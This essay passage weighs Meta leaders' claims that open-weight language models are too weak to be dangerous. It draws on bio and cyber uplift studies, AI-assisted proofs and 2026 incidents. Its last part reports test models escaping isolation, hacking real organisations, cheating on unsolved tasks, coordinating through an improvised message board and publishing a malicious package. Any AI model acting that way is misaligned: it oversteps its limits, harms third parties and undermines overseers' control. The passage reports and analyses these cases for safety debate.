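By this measure, a small child has taken in more data than a text that would take 170,000 years to read. If children learn how objects behave mainly by watching them, this difference helps explain why models can pass the bar exam but no robot can clear a dinner table as a ten-year-old can, a contrast that puzzled LeCun. The roboticist Hans Moravec had noticed the same pattern in earlier computers, which were good at chess and calculus and bad at everyday physical skills.

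The ratio itself is weak evidence, however. Fridman objected that language is already highly compressed, so a byte of text contains more information than a byte of vision. What a child sees also changes little from one moment to the next. If only a twentieth of the signal is new, the child's total drops to about 6 × 10¹³ bytes and the ratio to about 3. People born blind receive no visual data, yet they grow up with plenty of common sense.

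LeCun has since changed the figures. The Next Web reports that at the RAISE Summit in Paris in 2026, he put all the text on the internet at roughly 10¹⁴ bytes and the child's visual data at about the same. His figure for text had risen fivefold and his figure for the child had fallen tenfold, so the ratio of visual data to text fell from 50:1 to about 1:1. He drew the same conclusion, so his argument must rest on the kind of information video contains, not the amount. That argument may still be right. It supports the view that text alone won't lead to human-level intelligence, and perhaps that models are poor at planning physical actions.

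The ratio of the bytes a child has seen to the bytes in a model's training text doesn't measure how much dangerous know-how is in that text. A 300-page technical manual is about 600,000 bytes, or one part in 33 million of LeCun's 2 × 10¹³. If a developer removed every such manual on nerve agents from the training data, the ratio would still be 50, although the model might be much less useful to a poisoner. If the child watched the world for another 50 years, the ratio would rise steeply, but the child would have learned no chemistry from it. A count of bytes doesn't measure danger, which depends on whether particular pages are in the training text and whether the model can use them.

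### Current models and future ones

Premises 3 and 5 are about *current* language models, so the conclusion is too. Someone who accepts the whole argument has a reason to release Llama 2, but not yet a reason to promise that Meta will release Llama 5. To justify that promise, they also need the premise that later models will lack the dangerous abilities. The forecast that language models will never reach human-level intelligence doesn't supply this premise, because models could become far more useful to criminals without reaching that level.

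Clegg accepted this limit in a July 2023 Financial Times article, quoted by Social Media Today. He contrasted the chatbots of the day with "supersized frontier models" that might in theory become superintelligent, and said that people were "still in the foothills debating the perils we might find at the mountaintop". He wrote that such advances "may necessitate a different response" if they became more plausible, but that there was time for both the technology and the guardrails to develop.

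Clegg's reassurance therefore depended on there being time before models became dangerous, and on someone noticing when they had, which for open weights means noticing before the release. He also associated the danger with superintelligence, but a much less capable model could give a poisoner real help.

LeCun told Fridman that systems able to understand the world, remember, reason and plan would take "at least a decade and probably much more". But when Fridman asked what excited him about future versions of Llama, LeCun said he hoped later generations would be "capable of planning" and have some model of how the world works. He couldn't say how long the research would take to reach the product. Meta's researchers were therefore working on abilities that would make premise 5 false, and hoped to build them into Llama.

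Many critics worried more about the policy of releasing models openly than about Llama 2 itself, so showing that Llama 2 was harmless could not settle the disagreement. Perrigo, who had interviewed LeCun for TIME, wrote in his newsletter that people concerned about AI risk tended to think open release could become dangerous as the tools became more capable of harm. He expected companies to begin training systems with 10 or 100 times more computing power.

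A company can build a lasting policy on the limitation claim if it makes the claim a condition of release. It would test each new model for the missing abilities before releasing the weights, and withhold any model that had them. The policy would depend on the quality of the tests, and in June 2024 Meta's Rob Sherman complained that the benchmarks for such tests did not exist.

### What it means for the defence to depend on weak models

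Meta's critics have often treated the limitation claim as the foundation of the company's case for open weights. Whether that is fair depends on which kind of dependence they mean. The dependence is in *rhetoric* if a speaker uses the claim to persuade people, in *logic* if the speaker's argument fails without it, and in *what the speaker would do* if the speaker would stop supporting release on learning that the claim was false. These can occur separately. For example, a politician can repeat a point in every interview although the argument doesn't need it, and a chief executive's policy can depend on a condition he seldom mentions.

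Clegg relied on the claim most in his rhetoric. His headline-making phrase, "quite stupid", was an answer to a question about danger. Yet his Financial Times article also gave reasons for openness that would apply to clever models. National Technology News' *Openness around AI is ‘the way forward’* lists several of them: a few large corporations could not keep such a basic technology to themselves for ever, open sourcing had a good record, and openness allowed outside scrutiny.

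These are reasons to want open models, but they don't show that releasing a capable one is safe. Clegg's example of scrutiny was BlenderBot 2, an earlier Meta chatbot. Researchers found that they could trick it into remembering misinformation, and Meta made BlenderBot 3 more resistant. But this didn't fix the copies of BlenderBot 2 that people already had. That is a minor problem with a chatbot that can be tricked this way, but a serious one with a model that can help make weapons. Clegg's argument that release was safe therefore still depended on the models being weak, or on some substitute for that premise.

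It is harder to tell what Clegg would do if models became strong, because he wrote only that a different response "may" be necessary. He was still recommending open models when LeCun was setting up his company, though they were far more capable than Llama 2 by then. City AM reports that he urged countries to run them on their own infrastructure to reduce their reliance on American technology, and said he would not be "particularly squeamish" about Chinese ones. Perhaps he never meant to withdraw his support, or perhaps he thinks models are still far from strong enough to need a different response.

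LeCun relied on the claim that language models are not dangerous when he told TIME that current models gave no help with bioweapons. But his main reason for supporting open weights was to prevent the concentration of power, which he told Fridman was "a much bigger danger than everything else". As an example of what open weights allow instead, he described a project in India to fine-tune Llama 2 to speak all 22 of the country's official languages.

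That reason gets stronger as models improve, because it matters much more who controls an adviser when the adviser is brilliant. So learning that models were strong would probably not have changed LeCun's mind about release. He would have needed a different argument that release was safe, and he already had his "good AI against your bad AI" argument.

Unlike Clegg, Zuckerberg made little public use of the claim that the models were limited, but in April 2024 he made open release conditional on what they could do. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks of superintelligence (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*). If he meant this, his support for release depended more on the models' limits than Clegg's or LeCun's did.

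Zuckerberg's words are weak evidence of what he would do, since a company that wanted to keep an expensive model for commercial reasons could say the same. He also has not treated every advance as a reason to stop releasing weights. Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open in October 2026 while advertising its skill at long and complex tasks, so any ability that would make him hold a model back is more specific than being good at planning.

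## Whether a language model helps an attacker more than a web search does

Many AI companies have said that they would hold a model back, or protect it more heavily, if it gave people real help with biological weapons. LeCun denied that the models of early 2024 gave such help. He told TIME that they only regurgitate public data, "which means you can get it from Google".

LeCun's argument that release is safe holds only if people can do about as much with a search engine as with a model, and researchers can test whether that is true.

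### How an uplift study works

Researchers use the word *uplift* for how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with other resources. To measure it, they split volunteers into two groups at random, so that the more skilled ones don't collect in one group. Both groups get the same task and can search the internet, but only one can use a model. Experts then grade the results, preferably without knowing which group produced them. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they set a substitute task, such as writing a plan, answering technical questions or doing harmless laboratory work.

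The two groups' average scores will differ a little by luck even if the model doesn't help. Researchers therefore calculate a *p-value*, the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the one they observed if the model made no difference. By convention, they call the gap statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05. Otherwise they have a *null result*.

A null result means that the researchers did not find convincing evidence of an effect, which is different from finding evidence that there is no effect. With only a few volunteers, luck can produce large differences between groups, so a small study can easily miss a model that helps quite a lot. The *confidence interval*, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, is more informative. A narrow range around zero is good evidence that the model hardly helps, while a wide one is weak evidence either way. Even a narrow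 range applies only to the models, people and task in the study.

### RAND's study and LeCun's summary of it

LeCun was citing a study that RAND had publicised on 25 January 2024, the day before he spoke to TIME. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) formed 12 teams of three researchers and asked each team to play a group planning a biological attack. They wrote four scenarios, including one about a doomsday cult and one about a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others each also had one of two unidentified language models, called A and B. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours.

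Four experts in biology and four in security scored the written plans from 1, for an unworkable plan, to 9, for a flawless one. Mouton and colleagues combined the biological and operational scores by taking the square root of their product, so a plan that was hopeless in one respect could not score well overall. Teams with only the internet averaged 3.52 and teams with a model averaged 3.30, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). Teams with model A did slightly better than the internet teams and teams with model B did worse, but neither difference was significant. None of the 12 teams produced a plan that the experts considered satisfactory.

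Some of what Mouton and colleagues wrote supports LeCun's summary that models do not help. They concluded that the models of summer 2023 could not plan a biological weapons attack, and that the most troubling answers in the chat logs generally mirrored what was readily available online. RAND also announced the study in bold terms. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quotes the conclusion that language models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack", and objects that the researchers tested only planning.

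Mouton and colleagues' study was too small to rule out a benefit from using a model, and they wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". They estimated that the study could detect a difference of about one point, and that they would have needed ten times as many teams to detect a difference of 0.22. Their figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. An improvement of 0.8 could matter when the average plan scores less than 4.

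LeCun said the result came from models being unable to invent anything, but the chat logs contain evidence for another explanation. Model A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to Google. Users of model B got more answers, but lost time getting round its safeguards and checking its answers. Mouton and colleagues did not test any models that were fine-tuned or had no guardrails. LeCun was therefore defending open weights with a study of models that still had their refusals, which people can remove from an open-weight model.

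One further result favours him, because who was on a team seems to have mattered more than whether it had a model. Mouton and colleagues added a team of people skilled at getting round safeguards, and it scored 5.24, the highest of all, mainly because its members read published research carefully, not because of the model. However, only four experts graded its plan, and they did so without the group discussion that lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. Two other extra teams, whose members knew little about biology or language models, came last and third from last despite having a model.

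### OpenAI's and Meta's tests in 2024

A larger trial appeared within a week, in OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Participants had up to five hours for five research tasks, and experts graded their answers without knowing who had used the model. OpenAI gave the biologists a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, which avoided one of the main weaknesses of RAND's study.

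On a ten-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. It raised the completeness of their answers by 0.82 and 0.41. OpenAI found none of these gains statistically significant and concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". The model saved no time either. The participants' search records also suggested that relevant published material was easier to find than OpenAI had expected, which fits LeCun's remark about Google.

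According to Walsh, critics thought it was inappropriate for OpenAI to correct for the number of outcomes it tested, and the results would have been significant without the correction. Researchers who test many outcomes at once often require stronger evidence for each, because one is likely to look significant by luck. The estimated gains are small either way, though larger for people who already knew biology.

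Meta ran its own test before releasing Llama 3.1 and described the test in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Teams of two had six hours to write a fictitious plan for a biological or chemical attack. Some teams had no formal training, while others had some training and practical experience. The control teams had only the internet, and the rest also had Llama 3, set up to search the web, run code and consult hundreds of scientific papers. After experts graded the plans, Meta judged that there was a "low risk" that releasing the models would make such attacks more likely. Meta told the public in *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024) that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" from Llama 3.1 405B.

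Meta's test supported releasing Llama better than the study LeCun had cited, because Meta tested the model it was about to release and gave it useful tools. But Meta was judging its own product. Six hours is also a short time to benefit from a model, and the test did not include experts, who had gained the most in OpenAI's trial.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a review from December 2024, found that no study comparing a model with the internet had detected a significant increase in risk. The trials published by then had therefore not contradicted LeCun, but none was sensitive enough to prove him right.

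### Newer models and harder questions

Expert opinion was already shifting by January 2025, when the *International AI Safety Report* judged that models could write better step-by-step plans for biological and chemical weapons than people with a relevant doctorate could. It also said that novices could plan faster with models than with the internet alone.

Later that year, RAND published a paper with findings contrary to those of the study LeCun had cited. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) questioned three models from 2024: Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reported that all three gave accurate guidance on recreating live poliovirus, which they chose as a test case because the same kind of work applies to other viruses. They had released a first version of the paper in June 2025, less than a year after Meta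 published Llama 3.1's weights.

Meta detected no meaningful uplift from Llama 3.1 405B, while Brent and McKelvey of RAND concluded that the same model could guide someone towards a biological weapon. Both findings could be right. Brent and McKelvey had no control group, so they could not show that a person would get further with Llama than with a library. They also knew what to ask and could recognise a good answer, which a novice often can't. Their paper is evidence that the knowledge is in the weights, but it does not show how much that knowledge would help a particular attacker.

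Anthropic's 2025 trials measured how much its models help an attacker by comparing people who had the models with people who did not. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists the resulting ratios as 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, where 1 would mean no help. The ratios differ even though both models came from the same company in the same year, so a claim about whether language models in general help attackers is too broad to justify releasing any particular one.

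The clearest evidence against LeCun's claim comes from technical questions. The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) is a set of expert-written questions about practical problems in virology. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices took this test and others. Those with only the internet averaged 5.1% on the virology test, while those who also had language models averaged 27.7%. On a test about human pathogens, the scores were 10.4% and 41.3%.

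Across all the tests, access to models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, about three and a half times as high. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Its 95% confidence interval is 2.63 to 6.87, so luck is not a plausible explanation for the improvement.

Both groups could use Google, but the group with models did better, so the models offered more than people can get from Google in practice. The answers may all have been online, but the novices without models could not find them or put them together. Even so, novices with models still got most of the virology questions wrong, and making a virus is much harder than answering questions.

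Planning studies have continued to give mixed results. Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, studied attack planning by people with little or no scientific training. One group used a model from the start, another had only internet search, and a third wrote a plan using internet search and then revised it with the model. This let the researchers measure separately how much the model helped people create a plan and how much it helped them improve one.

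Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. They sometimes rated the instructions in model-assisted plans as highly as those of an expert teacher. The researchers could confirm a material advantage over public tools for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material, but not for biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. A model can therefore produce expert-quality instructions without measurably improving a person's plan, and LeCun's defenders can fairly cite this result.

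These ratios are not a sound basis for ranking the models, because they measure different things. Three times as many correct answers is not equivalent to a plan that scores three times as high. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cautions against directly comparing uplift estimates from different kinds of study.

### The trial in a working laboratory

None of these studies involved laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether language models help novices do such work. The trial took place in the summer of 2025 at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the volunteers attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on harmless tasks resembling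 those needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how to do it.

Of the 153 volunteers, 76 could use only the internet, and the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Staff judged the results without knowing which group had produced them.

Four people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without them (6.6%). One of the researchers wrote in an account published by the testing organisation METR (2026) that the result "surprised many experts". The trial's organisers wrote in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that it gave them "some confidence there was not a large effect".

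Hong and colleagues did find signs of a smaller benefit. In the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without them, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the model group got as far as 21 of those steps. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that a model made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their success.

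The range is wide because very few participants completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete them. At the actual completion rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It is good evidence against a very large effect on novices in mid-2025, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

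### How good answers can produce poor laboratory results

The results differ partly because experts write the test questions. Experts include the relevant details and use the right terms, whereas a novice in the lab may not know what has gone wrong or what to ask. Novices are also bad at recognising a wrong answer. In Hong and colleagues' trial, people who used the models more did not do better, and 40% of the model group never uploaded a photograph to the model.

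Text is also a poor way to teach what researchers call *tacit knowledge*, skills that people learn mainly by doing. Both groups in the trial said that YouTube had helped them more than any other resource, including any single model. LeCun had relied on the same idea in late 2023, when he posted that laboratory work was the hard part, as DailyAI reported. His comparison with building a rocket engine also relies on it.

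But the models also gave bad advice, and a later analysis suggests that this explains more of the failures than it first seemed to. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports on work by RAND and SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological threats. The researchers read the volunteers' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. They concentrated on one task in which people had to choose the right pieces of DNA before starting the practical work. This choice needs no manual skill, so a good model should be able to help.

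The notebooks suggest that clumsy laboratory work was a smaller problem than it appeared in the original analysis. According to that analysis, 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials had asked for the right ones, but only 12 of them completed the task. The notebooks showed that many had also requested wrong pieces, and 27 used a wrong combination in their final attempt. Another four used the wrong method. The 12 who succeeded were 41% of the remaining 29 people, who could have succeeded, compared with 21% of the original 56.

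Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that people who chose wrongly might have failed in the lab anyway. Those who chose correctly may also have been more able overall, so 41% is probably too high an estimate for everyone. Still, bad advice is a problem that better models can fix. The researchers report that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes and handle badly written questions better, so a similar trial today could well show more uplift.

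Researchers disagree about how much protection would remain if the advice were perfect. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also from SecureBio, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that people use “tacit knowledge” to describe skills of very different difficulty. They say a beginner can learn basic techniques in days or weeks, but diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They think the simplest kinds of biological misuse need only the basic skills. Brent and McKelvey make a similar argument, citing a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to make an explosive.

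Making an explosive is different from virology, however, and the record of biological terrorism supports LeCun's argument. Mouton and colleagues found only 36 attacks with a biological weapon among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, and at least half of the 36 killed nobody. But that record only shows how hard such attacks were before capable models existed.

Hong and colleagues' trial partly supports both sides. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because it takes skills usually learned from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices managed it without a model. Far fewer managed to assemble DNA or produce a harmless virus. Inexperience seems to be a weak obstacle at some steps and a strong one at others, so an attacker who gets past the easy steps may still fail.

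### Which evidence should decide a release

A laboratory trial is closer than a written test to the harm people fear. A developer that wants to know whether a novice could make a virus next month with a particular model's help should give a good trial much more weight than the model's score on a virology test.

A developer publishing weights has to ask a broader question, because people will keep the model for years and some will know far more than a novice. The trial measured what beginners got out of the models with a few hours' training in using them. The test scores are better evidence of what the models contain, which more skilled users or better software may bring out later. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. A worst-case estimate is closer to what a developer needs when it can't take the model back, and OpenAI attempted one for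 gpt-oss.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with basic university biology may gain more from a language model than novices do, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. OpenAI's 2024 trial weakly supports this. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models could support weapons development. That case is a reason not to base a release decision on novices alone, although it doesn't measure how much Claude helped the scientists.

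The size of the possible harm also affects how to read a null result. The developer of an ordinary product might reasonably act on the best estimate, which in the laboratory trial was a 1.4-fold improvement. But if a release could contribute to an epidemic and can't be undone, the developer should pay at least as much attention to the top of the range, 2.6. Greater success in a laboratory does not increase the danger in proportion, however, because an attacker faces other obstacles. The forecasters in Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely.

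On this evidence, LeCun overstated what RAND had found, but his conclusion that a language model helps no more than a search engine was a reasonable guess about the models of 2023. It is now false for difficult technical questions, which novices answer far better with a model than with a search engine. It remains unproven for laboratory work, where the best trial used models that are now more than a year old.

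Some developers now judge whether a release is safe by comparing the model with existing open-weight models rather than with a search engine. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial with 20 people that compared Beam with Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. It calls Beam's contribution to biological-weapons capability "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline". It also reports that several models scored between 58.6% and 78.2% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous chemical knowledge, where guessing would yield 25%, but cautions that a high score does not show that a model can help make a weapon. If Beam adds little to Kimi K3, that may be a good reason to release it, but it does not show that either model is as harmless as a search engine.

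## Whether language models can plan, act and discover new things

In hacking, a language model's output can be the attack itself, whereas in biology a novice with a good answer from a model still has months of laboratory work to do. Computer security is therefore a good field for testing two other claims Meta's leaders made about language models. Clegg reassured people about Llama 2 by saying that it had no autonomous intelligence, and LeCun told TIME that models gave no help with bioweapons because they could not invent anything.

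### What Llama could do when Meta released it

Before releasing Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, Meta tested whether the model made people better at breaking into computers and whether it could break into them on its own (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024, *CYBERSECEVAL 3*).

For the study of people, Meta recruited 62 of its employees. Half were experts in attacking systems, and half had technical jobs but no security background. Each person spent an hour on a simulated break-in without a language model, then an hour on another break-in of similar difficulty with Llama's help. The exercises followed the usual phases of an attack: surveying the network, finding a weakness, exploiting it and gaining fuller control of the machine.

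With Llama, the novices completed 22% more phases and took about nine minutes less on each. The experts completed 6% fewer phases and saved less than two minutes on each, and one of them said the AI was "as bad as I am". None of these differences was statistically significant, and no novice finished a whole exercise.

Because everyone used Llama in the second hour, practice from the first hour may have made the model look more helpful than it was. But some volunteers ran short of time then, and some sat through long answers because they thought the observers wanted complete ones, which worked against the model. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the study could detect only large effects, so it is good evidence that Llama did not turn novices into capable hackers but weak evidence that it gave them no help.

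Meta tested whether Llama could carry out a cyberattack without human help by setting it up as an *agent*, with software that repeatedly carries out the commands the model writes and returns the results so that it can choose the next step. It had to carry out the stages of a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, against a test machine with known weaknesses. In 85 runs, it was good at identifying what was running on the network and sometimes spotted a weakness, but every attempt to exploit one failed.

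Wan and colleagues judged the risk of autonomous attacks to be low. But they said they had not fine-tuned the model, prompted it to reason step by step or used more elaborate agent software, and that skilled people who did these things might have more success. For an open-weight model, this is a serious gap in the test, because anyone who downloaded Llama in 2024 can still connect it to agent software from 2026.

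Llama did better at deception. Meta had a version that didn't refuse requests try to talk victims, played by other language models, into things like opening a malicious file. Human graders gave it an average of 2.62 out of 5 for persuasiveness, compared with 2.90 for GPT-4 Turbo. The scores are only a rough guide to how real people would react, but Wan and colleagues concluded that Llama could help someone run moderately convincing scams on a larger scale. Such scams require little planning and no invention, and they are close to the harm that Blumenthal and Hawley had asked Zuckerberg about.

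### How the statements of 2023 and 2024 hold up

Clegg was right that Llama 2 could not act on its own in any significant way. *LLMs as Hackers* (2023) tested whether language models could gain administrator access to a Linux computer without human help, and the Llama 2 models achieved none of the objectives. The Llama 3 tests also support LeCun's argument as it applies to Meta's own models.

However, LeCun was talking about language models in general, and some closed models were already more capable. In February 2024, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* reported an agent that exploited 11 of 15 website weaknesses, given five attempts at each. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, exploited one, and none of the open-source models tested exploited any.

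LeCun could have answered that the agent was only retrieving attacks from its training data and adapting them. Wan and colleagues mention that a critic made much the same objection to a related experiment with GPT-4, suggesting that the model had only applied exploits that were already published. The objection may be correct, but the result is no less worrying, because many website owners are slow to repair known weaknesses, and a program can break into their sites by recognising a known weakness and applying a known attack.

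At the time, the claim that models could not act alone was accurate for Llama but a poor description of language models in general.

### New results in mathematics

The claim that models cannot invent anything has held up less well. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and was the most famous open problem in mathematics, sets a tight limit on how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. No proof existed before, so the model could not have looked one up.

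Alpöge wrote the proof in about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after using two independent tools to confirm that it proved the right statement and several separate programs to check the reasoning. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a further check on the University of Waterloo's computers, which compiled all 175,187 files without an error. Alpöge works for the company that sells Claude, but the result can be checked without relying on his word.

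It is harder to settle how much of the proof was Claude's work. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026). But he stresses that a brilliant mathematician guided the model for months, and he thinks that current AI could not have done it alone. Alpöge's own account is consistent with a partnership. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he describes steering the search from a simpler setting towards the full problem and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

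Other results needed less guidance. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts Alpöge's months of work with the 377 mathematical results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that in November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger one.

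On 24 November OpenAI released AI solutions to two problems in optimisation. Sophie Huiberts, who studies the subject, calls them the field's two big open problems in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). One solution is a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, the task of finding the best plan when all the constraints are simple sums. The number of steps such an algorithm needs does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. The other disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges connects any two corners of a many-sided shape, even in many dimensions.

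LeCun's defenders could still say that the models are recombining what people have written. Torres notes that one number theorist said the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Mathematicians also don't yet know how many new ideas it contains, because hardly anyone can follow it. Rubinstein's readable version, which he is writing with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still rested on 13 unproved steps.

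But human mathematicians also build on earlier work, and people still call the result a discovery. The safety of a release doesn't depend on whether a new result came from a deep idea or from an enormous recombination of old ones. LeCun's claim that whatever a model could provide, "you can get it from Google", is now false even for the best-known problem in mathematics.

A proof in number theory is harmless, and it doesn't show that a model can invent a pathogen. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson titled his post on the proof *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joke about the 2021 phrase for models that only repeat patterns in their training text. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, argued that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test" (quoted in Mowshowitz,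 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

If Yudkowsky is right, the danger differs greatly between fields. A computer can check a proof or test an attack on software without human help, so a model can try thousands of variations and learn from each. Testing a change to a biological virus takes laboratory work and time. The mathematical results are therefore a stronger warning about hacking than about biology.

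### From proofs to flaws in software

In 2024, Wan and colleagues found no evidence that AI was better than existing tools and human techniques at finding and exploiting flaws in software of realistic size. They thought this required many steps of reasoning with feedback from other programs, which the language models of the time could not do.

As of late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they find serious flaws in widely used programs. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found them in audits using OpenAI and Google models, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws leaked early, and organisations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily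 restricted access to their sites. Five days after the fixes, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but there were no reports of mass attacks.

The PHP flaws show how much a model can now help a skilled person, but they are not an example of models acting alone, because people ran those audits. A criminal could have run a similar audit and kept the findings secret.

### The break-ins of 2026

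The claim that models cannot act without a person directing them also failed. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had given the models hacking exercises but had not meant them to attack real organisations.

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Anthropic's models were supposed to find a hidden piece of information on a simulated network. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the exercises, had left the connection open. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that three models had broken into three real organisations, mostly by basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords. Anthropic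 had managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

Anthropic at first considered this closer to an operational failure than to *misalignment*, in which a model behaves in ways its developers do not want. The models had written in their reasoning that the systems they were attacking were part of a simulation, and the company believed this explained their behaviour.

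Anthropic changed its assessment after investigating further. It reran the most worrying case, which involved Claude Mythos 5, from various points and altered the evidence the model saw. When the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It also regretted relying so heavily on the models' own statements about what they believed. The break-ins happened because the test was badly sealed and because the model behaved badly once it got out.

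With no open connection available, OpenAI's models got round the controls meant to isolate them, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI attributed much of this to cheating. The test contained 898 tasks, of which OpenAI's models had never solved 198, and agents stuck on these looked for the answers elsewhere. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they shared discoveries through a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's systems. OpenAI called the models' actions misaligned with their assigned tasks.

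Less is public about Meta's case. According to ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026), Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, which it had also hired, and said its model had then "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service". The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 in a letter, but Meta had not publicly confirmed this, according to the AI Incident Database. Meta promised a report. Meta's explanation resembles Anthropic's first one, so it is too early to conclude that only the set-up was at fault.

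These incidents are hard to reconcile with the claim that language models cannot plan. Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious software package. It needed an account to do so, the account required an email address, and getting an email address seemed to require a phone number, which cost money. The model tried several ways of getting the money, failed, went back a step and found an email service that did not require a phone number. Fifteen real systems then installed the package. The model had broken a goal into parts and changed course when one of them failed, without a person directing it. LeCun might still call this an inefficient search rather than planning, and the Anthropic runs did take between 10 and 34 hours of active work.

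LeCun told TIME that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. Anthropic's findings are consistent with that claim, as it found no sign that its models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned exercises. The harm came from models going too far to finish a task. So even if AI does not seek power, it could still act against people's wishes.

The tests also differed from ordinary use, because Anthropic and OpenAI had asked the models to hack and ran them without the usual safeguards. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. This is reassuring about closed models, but less so about open-weight models, which users can also run without safeguards.

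### What open-weight models have been shown to do

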